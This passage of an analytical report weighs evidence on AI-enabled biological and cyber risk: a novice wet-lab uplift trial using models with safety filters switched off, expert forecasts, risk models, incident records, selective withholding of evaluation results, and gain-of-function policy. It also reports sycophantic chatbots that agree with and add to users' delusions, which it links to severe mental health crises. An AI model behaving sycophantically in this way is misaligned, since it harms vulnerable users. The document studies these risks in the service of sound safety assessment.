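### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial in which novices did the work by hand. The few earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or were brief.

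Bengio and colleagues wrote that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, had helped pay for a study of novices and had not yet published the results. That study is almost certainly the one by Hong and colleagues, who list the Forum among their three funders. Their paper is dated 18 February 2026, after the Safety Report came out.

Industry money is a fair reason to look closely at a reassuring result. The Forum had a representative on the trial's advisory board, and staff at several AI companies helped with the design, though the funders had no authority over it. But the team registered its main outcome before the trial began, and fixed its analysis plan before it knew who had been in which group. The staff who judged the samples didn't know the groups either. The team has also published its analysis code.

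The 153 participants came from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions. All of them received four hours of training in how to use AI before they were randomly assigned, 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet group.

The internet group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers. The AI group could use these and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. Nobody could ask another person for help. Participants could read online forums but not post in them, and the team blocked email and messaging.

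The trial had five tasks, which together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. To keep the trial safe, the team used harmless materials and designed the tasks so that the product of one was no use in the next. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI managed this, or 5.2%, against five of the 76 with only the internet, or 6.6%. The separate tasks gave a mixed picture:

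| Task | AI group minus internet group, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 | −9.9 to 6.9 |
| Pipetting | 4.2 | −8.6 to 16.9 |
| Cell culture | 13.6 | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| Molecular cloning | −2.8 | −14.9 to 9.2 |
| Virus production | 6.3 | −5.2 to 17.8 |
| RNA measurement | 3.8 | −5.6 to 13.4 |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, but every interval includes zero, so chance could explain each difference. The clearest sign of help was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% compared with 62.5%) and statistically significant. However, the team tested several outcomes without adjusting for their number, so one may appear significant by chance.

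A count of finished tasks also misses partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed each step except the last one in molecular cloning. AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further in them, even though few in either group finished.

Because so few people finished, the team also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. From this, they estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The team decided on this analysis after seeing the data, so it carries less weight than the planned comparison.

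For the three core tasks together, the same model gave a ratio of 1.32, although the AI group had done slightly worse. The model uses the results of each task to adjust its estimates for the others, and the AI group had done better at most of them. This is a reasonable way to get more out of sparse data, but it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for the results of one to improve the estimates for another, and AI seems to have helped more with some than with others.

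The records of how people used AI help to explain the weak result. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for molecular cloning they often suggested the wrong sequences and supplies. As a result, people with AI first requested supplies sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

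Some participants may have used AI badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a problem that a novice wouldn't know how to describe. But people who used AI more did not do significantly better at cell culture, so more use alone might not have changed much.

### How much could the trial have detected?

A study's statistical power is its chance of finding a significant effect if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers commonly aim for at least 80%. Hong and colleagues aimed for 90% and calculated that they needed about 75 people per group, expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks.

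Outsiders were too optimistic as well. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and practised forecasters to predict the results. The forecast success rates were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group.

In the event only nine people out of 153 succeeded, and the trial lost much of its power. A short calculation shows how much. Suppose that the true success rate is 6.6% with the internet and 22% with AI. If researchers repeated the trial many times, the gap between the groups would vary by chance, and its standard error (the typical size of that variation) would be

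√(0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 77) ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points.

A standard two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power only if the true gap is at least about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 15.4 percentage points. That would be a rise from 6.6% to 22%, so the trial could reliably detect only an effect that more than tripled the success rate.

Hong and colleagues tested only for improvement (a one-sided test), which lowers the figure to about 20%. Their exact test is somewhat stricter than this approximation when numbers are small, so the real threshold is probably a little higher.

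Their own calculations are similar. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the share of novices who finished from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the share to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. So the trial would probably have missed an effect that nearly doubled the share of novices who finished.

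The trial is still good evidence, at least for these tasks and models, against an effect as large as the rise of more than 20 points that the team had planned for. The interval around the result runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, which excludes a rise that large but just includes a doubling of the success rate. Once the results are in, this interval is a better guide than power, which describes what a study can detect before anyone has seen the data.

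A government therefore shouldn't take the headline result as evidence that AI is safe. The trial can't rule out a doubling, which could matter a great deal when the possible harm is a pandemic. The estimate of 1.42 isn't a good reason for alarm either. Its interval includes values below one, which would mean that AI makes success less likely. Even if AI does improve performance on single tasks, an attack requires much more.

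A trial using a two-sided test would need roughly 320 people per group, more than four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Giving participants more time so that more of them finish would be cheaper. Researchers could also use progress through the smaller steps as the main outcome from the start.

### How much does a trial from 2025 say about 2026?

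When the trial began, participants were using models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available for the last few weeks of the trial. All of these models are now more than a year old, and developers have since released several more capable generations.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They mention newer AI systems built for biology that make far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences. Such errors held participants back in molecular cloning, so a trial today might well find more uplift on that task. People are also becoming more experienced with AI. It is less clear whether newer models would help much with the manual skills that participants turned to YouTube for.

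The problem will recur with every trial of this kind. In a post by a member of the trial team, METR notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but this trial took four people more than a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a roundtable where one participant said that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and tested models from 2022.

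METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and using them to check what the quicker benchmarks mean. If a trial reveals a problem, the developer can strengthen the safeguards on a model it still controls. This wouldn't work for a model people have already downloaded.

It is harder to find people who can run a laboratory trial with 150 novices than to fund one. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is between METR's estimates for two leading biology benchmarks, about $0.4 million and $2.9 million.

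As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The closest evidence is a trial that Anthropic reported with Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, in which biologists with PhDs wrote protocols for a catastrophic biological scenario. They scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference, although the graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable. This suggests that AI now helps experts plan, but the trial did not test what anyone could do in a laboratory.

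### Do materials and practical skill still protect us?

Sceptics argue that the debate pays too much attention to information. Peppin and colleagues describe an attack as a chain of stages: forming the intention, settling on an idea, obtaining the biological data, producing a living agent, testing it and releasing it. Information helps mainly in the early stages, while the later ones require equipment, materials and skills. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access. They knew of no study that had measured how better information affects the rest of the chain.

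The laboratory trial partly supports this view. Models that did very well on benchmarks didn't help novices complete more of the core work, even though the trial provided the laboratory and supplies. A real attacker would have to find both without being noticed. The trial also left out joining the separate tasks into one project.

But some of its results count against the sceptics' view. The team had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge that people normally learn from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Five people in that group completed all three core tasks with no AI, no teacher and hardly any experience. Practical skill is evidently a serious barrier, but some novices can get past it in eight weeks.

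AI may also weaken the barrier. Bengio and colleagues report that models can already supply some tacit knowledge and can give real-time advice based on video and sound. A novice who can't describe a problem might be able to show it to the camera instead.

Much of the disagreement is about how the stages combine. Suppose an attacker has to get through five stages, with a 1 in 10 chance at each. The chance of getting through all five is 1 in 100,000. If AI doubles the chance at one stage, the overall chance rises to 2 in 100,000. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely at every stage, the overall chance rises to about 5 in 100,000. But if one stage is practically impossible for every attacker, improving the chances at other stages makes almost no difference.

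Sceptics tend to see at least one stage as close to impossible for a novice. People who worry more see a series of difficult stages, several of which AI could make somewhat easier. No experiment has settled this disagreement, because researchers can't responsibly test the last stages. The risk also depends on how many people would try, which no uplift study measures. Estimates of real-world risk therefore depend heavily on judgement, even when there are good experiments on the earlier stages.

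The experts at the roundtable thought policymakers should avoid overconfidence in both directions. An impressive answer from a model doesn't mean anyone could use it, and today's obstacles may not last. This seems right, and the second point is easier to neglect after a null result.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Someone with laboratory training already has much of the tacit knowledge that novices lack, so the need for practical skill is less of a barrier to a trained attacker. Some participants at the roundtable were more concerned about specialised AI tools for biological design, which could let trained people attempt more.

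A laboratory trial with experts would help to show whether AI helps experts more than novices, and METR thinks researchers should start designing one now. It would be considerably harder to run, because teams of experts are harder to recruit than students and success at new research is harder to score than success at an established procedure. It would also need closer oversight, since participants could do far more with what they learned.

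## What do incidents, forecasts and scenarios add where experiments are missing?

When an experiment is impossible or unethical, assessors use records of past harm, expert judgement, and scenarios and models of what would follow from a set of assumptions. For example, a laboratory trial cannot show how many people will try to misuse AI next year, and researchers could not ethically assign half of a group of people in a mental health crisis to a chatbot that may make the crisis worse.

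### How a harm enters the record

Several organisations keep public lists of AI incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents from news reports. Researchers at MIT classify the entries in another collection, the AI Incident Database. AI companies, doctors and courts produce more detailed records of fewer cases. A harm has to pass through several filters to reach any of them:

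| Record | How a case gets in | What is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Incident database | Someone notices the harm, connects it with AI and makes it public | Private harms, and harms in places with little press coverage |
| Company threat report | An attacker uses that company's model, and the company detects this and decides to publish | Attackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers |
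| Clinical case report | A patient sees a doctor and mentions the chatbot, and the doctor writes up the case | People who never seek treatment, and cases too ordinary for a journal |
| Court filing | Someone sues, usually after serious harm | Harms too small to sue over, and disputes that the parties settle privately |

A count of such cases depends on how many harms occur and what share of them people report. Suppose AI causes 100 incidents of some kind in each of two years. In the first year, people report 10% of them, so a database gains 10 entries. In the second, the press takes more interest and people report 15%, so the database gains 15. The count has risen by 50% with no change in harm. The count can also fall while harm rises. If 150 incidents happen in the third year but people report only 6%, the database gains nine entries, and a reader would think the problem was shrinking.

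Calculating a rate of harm requires the number of people exposed, which even a complete count of incidents would not provide. If the number of weekly chatbot users grows from 700 million to a billion and the risk to each user stays the same, incidents will rise by about 43%.

Records of harm are better evidence of what people do with AI than of how often they do it. Bengio and colleagues draw on companies' security analyses to report that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations. An experiment could not have shown this, because it concerns what real attackers choose to do. A large collection of cases can also show which kinds of attack are worth studying. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, used more than 12,000 AI-related cyber incidents to help identify typical attacks, then asked experts which steps take attackers the most effort.

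### Chatbots and mental health

The United Nations panel reports links between several severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal, and sycophantic AI, which reinforces a user's beliefs whether or not those beliefs are true. The reported links leave open whether the chatbot caused the harm.

A case report or court filing may include the person's conversation with the chatbot, which is more than doctors usually have when they look for the cause of a breakdown. If the transcript shows the chatbot agreeing with a delusion for weeks and adding to it, a reader can see how the harm might have happened. The evidence for a causal link is stronger if the symptoms began after heavy use, eased when the person stopped, and returned when they started again. But a single case has no comparison group, and a legal complaint gives only one side's account.

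Chatbots have so many users that some suicides will follow a conversation with one by coincidence. The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 63,000 of 700 million users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. A death soon after a conversation is therefore weak evidence by itself that the chatbot contributed, and what the chatbot wrote matters much more than the timing.

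Usage data show how many vulnerable people are talking to chatbots. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users show signs of an acute crisis, which is a good reason to design chatbots with these users in mind, whatever caused the crises.

Because only 0.07% of users show such signs in a given week, an ordinary trial would be of little help, even with healthy volunteers. Among 1,000 typical users, researchers could expect fewer than one case a week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 0.14%, they would need about 34,000 people in each group.

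Observational studies, in which researchers follow people without assigning them to groups, can include that many people if a company shares its data. However, lonely or distressed people may turn to chatbots more often, so heavy users could be in worse health even if the chatbot were helping them. Measuring people's health before they start using a chatbot partly solves this problem.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. Because this sudden change didn't depend on how users felt, comparing conversations before, during and after it would give better evidence about causes than comparing heavy and light users. However, a few days may be too short for a crisis to develop, and outsiders would need OpenAI's data to make this comparison.

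The evidence is good enough to warn that chatbots may make some crises worse, and to justify making them less sycophantic. But it can't support an estimate of how many crises they cause or show their overall effect on mental health. The UN panel also sees promise in accessible mental health tools, and incident databases are unlikely to include people whom chatbots helped.

### Asking people for probabilities

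The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, usually surveys both experts in the subject and "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. Participants give the probability of a precisely defined event. They may also give a conditional forecast, which is the probability they would assign if something else turned out to be true. The institute then usually reports the median, the middle answer when all are put in order.

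In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It was 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test described in the previous section.

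If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get round safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. So the experts thought these two measures could prevent most of the added risk.

Forecasts can vary widely around a median. Parry and colleagues asked a similar question in the survey that accompanied the laboratory trial of novices. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

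The two studies also give a reason not to take conditional forecasts literally. OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists within months of the first survey, so the median expert's estimate of the risk should have risen to 1.5%. The later survey began after that, but its median was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the participants were different and the later survey's question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. A capability may seem more alarming before it exists, or experts may have come to trust the test less.

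Bengio and colleagues quote the institute's forecasts mainly for what AI will be able to do. In one study, experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. In another, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

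Getting experts to agree would remove only some of the uncertainty in their forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. The same panel had to predict what share of its members would eventually say that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. These shares can differ from the probability of each outcome, since someone who is 90% sure of moderate progress may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics pointed out a problem with this framing, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

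### Four scenarios for 2030

A scenario describes a possible future without necessarily saying how likely it is. The OECD worked with Bengio and colleagues on four of them, all of which they consider plausible:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | What could lead there | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help | Larger training runs stop paying off, or investment falls | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting much faster after 1960 |
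| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants, but can't reliably learn new skills | Existing methods bring smaller gains | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Do many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Computing power and data keep growing, and methods improve | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | Breakthroughs, with AI speeding up its own development | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

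Small differences in the rate of progress can lead to different scenarios. At the end of 2025, AI systems could complete well-specified software tasks of about 30 minutes with 80% reliability. Bengio and colleagues use an estimate that this length doubles every seven months, while the UN panel gives a range of four to seven months. After four years, the length would be about 58 hours (a week and a half of work) if it doubled every seven months, and 2,048 hours (about a working year) if it doubled every four. Only the faster rate would reach the month-long tasks in the third scenario within that time, and it would far exceed them.

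By July 2026 the UN panel was describing progress as rapid and in some areas accelerating. The OECD's first scenario, in which progress stalls before 2030, therefore looks less likely than when it was written, though it could still happen.

The scenarios describe what AI can do but not the harm it causes. A government can use them to check whether a plan would still make sense if AI turned out much more or less capable than expected. To compare how large different dangers are, it also needs a way to estimate how much harm those capabilities would cause.

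### Multiplying the steps to harm

Quantitative risk models try to make that connection. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, describes its method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The basic formula is:

risk = how often someone starts the chain of events × the probability that the chain is completed × the harm if it is.

The middle term multiplies the chances of the separate steps, as in the earlier example of a five-stage attack. Each step's probability has to be its chance of success given that the earlier steps worked. Suppose that half of all attackers can break into a network and half can stay hidden inside one. People who can break in are probably more skilled than average. If 80% of them can also stay hidden, the chance that an attacker can do both is 40%, rather than the 25% you get by multiplying the two overall rates.

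Nobody knows these numbers exactly, so experts give a range for each one. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value from each range, with likelier values coming up more often, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the final estimate is.

Uncertainty grows quickly when a model multiplies uncertain estimates. Suppose a model multiplies six factors, each of which could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel out, and the product could be off by a factor of about 15 (3^√6) in either direction. If the same mistake pushes all six in the same direction, the product could be off by a factor of 729 (3^6).

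Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used six factors to model the risk of an individual or very small group causing an epidemic. The factors are the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would get past other obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack spreads widely, and the number of deaths. In the AI scenario, the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza rises by 10 percentage points, and AI helps with planning the attack.

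| | Without this AI | With this AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of such an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 90% range for that chance | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |

The number of capable people rises about elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold, mainly because Righetti assumes that graduates are less likely to try than trained biologists. The model also assumes that AI would double the share of non-specialists who try, which is a guess about people's intentions that a laboratory trial can't check. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower median estimates, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

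History isn't much of a check either. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent biological attacks puts an upper limit on the risk, but 50 years without a given type of attack rules out only annual risks above about 6%, with 95% confidence. Both of Righetti's estimates are well below that.

Cyberattacks are common enough to give modellers more data. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part worked on one scenario, a ransomware attack on smaller companies. Using a version of the Delphi method, the experts gave estimates, discussed their differences and then estimated again.

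For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model make the estimates by playing five invented experts. In the one scenario that both the model and human experts estimated, the model's probabilities were close to the human ones, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's. The results for the eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

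In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated risk. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. The risk models are more useful for finding the step on which experts disagree most, so that researchers know what to measure next.

### Are these probabilities good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on any estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Both are Princeton computer scientists who contributed to the 2026 Safety Report, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a member of the writing group.

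Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI rely on personal judgement, because no past event resembles it and there is no established theory to calculate it from. By contrast, insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Judgements about AI vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

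According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a good record on other questions does little to show that someone's forecasts of rare dangers are accurate, because a forecaster could exaggerate every rare danger and still have an excellent record. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never gives a probability below 1%. The two differ on only about 1% of events, and their average scores on those events differ by about 0.01, so the overall difference is around 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per forecast. Luck has a much larger effect on the scores, and that effect shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Showing that the first forecaster is better would therefore take roughly 100 million forecasts under a common scoring rule.

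Forecasters argue that people who call a risk "negligible" are also making a forecast, just a vaguer one. With a number, others can see when someone's view changes and by how much. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021. It reached 70% on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still saying there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February.

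That is a good argument for forecasting events whose outcomes will soon be known. It is much weaker for forecasting extinction by 2100, because nobody can learn from the outcome in time. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, so the two sides are closer than the title of their essay suggests. The forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic lie somewhere in between, because forecasters can draw on the history of epidemics but have hardly any history for the part of the risk that comes from AI.

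Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking for more than a single probability. Imagine a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides you haven't seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six. From the sides you have seen alone, you might estimate one in three. All three answers are reasonable, and the gap between the lowest and highest shows how much you don't know.

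For AI risks, Lohn would ask experts to split 100% among the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and what is unknown. An expert who answers 25%, 75% and 0% implies a probability of 25%. So does an expert who answers 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%, because the evidence for catastrophe is again a quarter of all the evidence. But the first expert claims to know a great deal and the second almost nothing, and a government would want to know that before acting on the 25%.

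### How well have forecasters done on AI?

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament, especially superforecasters, underestimated progress on three benchmarks. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a difficult programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but an OpenAI model reached that score soon after the survey closed.

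The laboratory trial went the other way, because AI helped novices much less than forecasters expected:

| Question | Median or typical forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI match a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test? | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| What will the best score on the programming test be? | 14% in 2026 | At least 33% |
| How many novices with AI will complete the core laboratory tasks? | 27% | 5.2% |

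Neither superforecasters nor subject experts are consistently better at forecasting. In the laboratory trial, superforecasters came closest, with a median forecast of 16% for novices with AI. Virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off at 40%. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from 2022. That finding counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that superforecasters' estimates deserve more weight than AI experts' estimates.

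Estimates of harm depend both on how soon AI gains an ability and on how much that ability helps people in practice. Forecasters have tended to predict that AI would gain abilities later than it did, and in the one large laboratory trial so far, they overestimated how much AI would help people. These errors might cancel out, but nobody knows whether they do. After seeing the trial's results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters lowered their predicted success rates for novices using AI to 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Repeating the trial with current models would show whether these predictions are now too low.

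## Who decides what is withheld, and how can outsiders check the rest?

An assessment can summarise only the results its authors can see. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators withhold some chemical and biological results entirely and publish the rest in varying levels of detail. Their report gives no figure for how many results are missing.

### How missing results bias a summary

Suppose AI developers run ten evaluations of whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Seven results are reassuring and three are worrying, and the developers withhold the worrying three. Every published result is accurate, but the share of worrying results appears to readers to be zero when it is 30%.

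More research of the same kind wouldn't correct this. If the developers ran 100 evaluations and kept to the same practice, readers would see 70 results, all reassuring, and would become more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

Withholding only dangerous material can make a report misleading even if nobody intends it. A model's answers contain little that an attacker could use when it fails a test, but they may include working instructions when it succeeds. Evaluators who do this will therefore withhold worrying results more often than reassuring ones, unless they publish the scores and keep only the answers secret.

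Companies may also withhold results for worse reasons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about the painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. They also describe a less obvious form of selective reporting in AI, in which a company reports only tests run with a model's safeguards on. The model then looks less dangerous than it will be once someone bypasses the safeguards.

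Selective publication can also exaggerate a danger. A company may readily announce an alarming capability because it makes the product sound powerful, but may not write up a test that found nothing alarming. So readers can't assume that the truth is always worse than the published record.

Publishing the number of tests is an easy partial remedy. If readers know that there were ten evaluations and can see seven reassuring ones, they know that up to three were worrying. Leading medical journals go further. Since 2005, they have refused to publish clinical trials that researchers did not register in advance, so that others can notice when a trial's results never appear. AI developers have no comparable register for tests of dangerous capabilities.

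### Who makes the decision

Several kinds of organisation can keep a result from the public, and each controls a different part of the process:

| Who | What they control | What outsiders usually get |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Which tests to run, and which results to include in a model's safety documentation | A report whose omissions may be invisible |
| Government institutes | The results of their own tests, and details that developers share in confidence | Selected findings, and nothing from classified tests |
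| Scientific journals | Whether a paper appears, and with how much detail | The paper, sometimes with details removed |
| Research funders | Which experiments receive money, and on what conditions | Summaries of their decisions |
| Regulators | What companies have to publish and what they may remove | Whatever the law requires |

Developers have the most influence over what is withheld because they decide first. A journal can't ask for missing details from a study that a company never submits, and a regulator may not know which questions to ask.

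Governments hold some of the evidence. Pannu and colleagues note that in October 2024 a US national security memorandum directed the Department of Defense to advance classified evaluations of whether AI models could create or worsen biological threats. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute make up most of the Safety Report's secretariat. But the report synthesises published research, so it can't use findings the institute keeps confidential to support its conclusions, even if people close to the report know about them.

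### The bird flu papers

The best-known dispute over redaction involved H5N1, a bird flu virus. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, created versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

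The US government, which had helped fund the research, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It feared that someone could use those details to start a pandemic. The board could not enforce this recommendation, but both journals held the papers back while the discussion continued.

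In March 2012 the board reversed its position. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and supported publishing Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. There were several reasons:

- The revised papers gave a clearer account of the danger. The ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died, and the board no longer thought that the papers would immediately enable misuse.
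- The board had heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health agencies to recognise dangerous strains in birds.
- The government had no workable system for giving the missing details only to people who needed them. Rules on export control and freedom of information made it hard to create one.
- Flu monitoring depends on countries sharing virus samples, and they might share less if they could not see the results. A World Health Organization meeting in February had also favoured full publication.

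*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The first two reasons concern how dangerous and how useful the details were. The third concerns only the lack of a secure way to share the details, which doesn't make them any safer. If a good system for sharing them had existed in 2012, the board might well have stayed with redaction for at least one of the papers.

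In *Headwinds and harm* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against such experiments, asks for a single case in which they helped to develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. That is a fair challenge to broad claims about their usefulness, though the board's argument in 2012 was mainly about monitoring.

### US policy on dangerous research in 2026

The viruses already existed by the time the board saw the H5N1 papers. US policy has since focused on deciding which experiments to fund. The government paused some funding in 2014 and introduced a review panel in 2017. The panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them, according to Reason (2025), an American magazine critical of the system. A broader policy followed in 2024.

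The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has now replaced it. The White House approved the new policy on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. The seven ways include making an agent spread more easily, changing which species it infects, and helping it evade immunity. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) concludes that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

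A single independent body must review research that might fall under the ban, and should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. Scientists have to declare in writing whether their proposals fall into these categories, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" declarations. Researchers who fail to recognise and report banned work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy applies to all biological agents, whereas earlier rules focused on a limited list. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that officials now consider the possible consequences of the research. Pannu and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI models, though predicting consequences is harder than checking a list.

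The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter rules, thought the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research could prove either too lax or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, feared it would discourage infectious disease research in general. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, so nobody yet knows how strict the policy will be in practice.

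Purely computational research is exempt from the ban unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. A team can therefore use federal money to test whether an AI model designs dangerous viruses, but it would come under the policy if it proposed to build such a virus. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology.

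The policy does little to settle the question that the advisory board faced in 2011. It suggests that journals consider extra review for risky papers and lets funders attach conditions on how researchers share information, but authors and editors still largely make the final decision about what to print. The independent review body must report on its recommendations every year but leave out confidential business information, information that could compromise security, and several other kinds of sensitive material. Outsiders may therefore learn how often it approved research but not be able to judge whether it was right to do so.

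### Giving vetted people access

Managed access provides the system that was missing in 2012. Researchers publish their main findings and give the sensitive data or methods only to people who pass a check.

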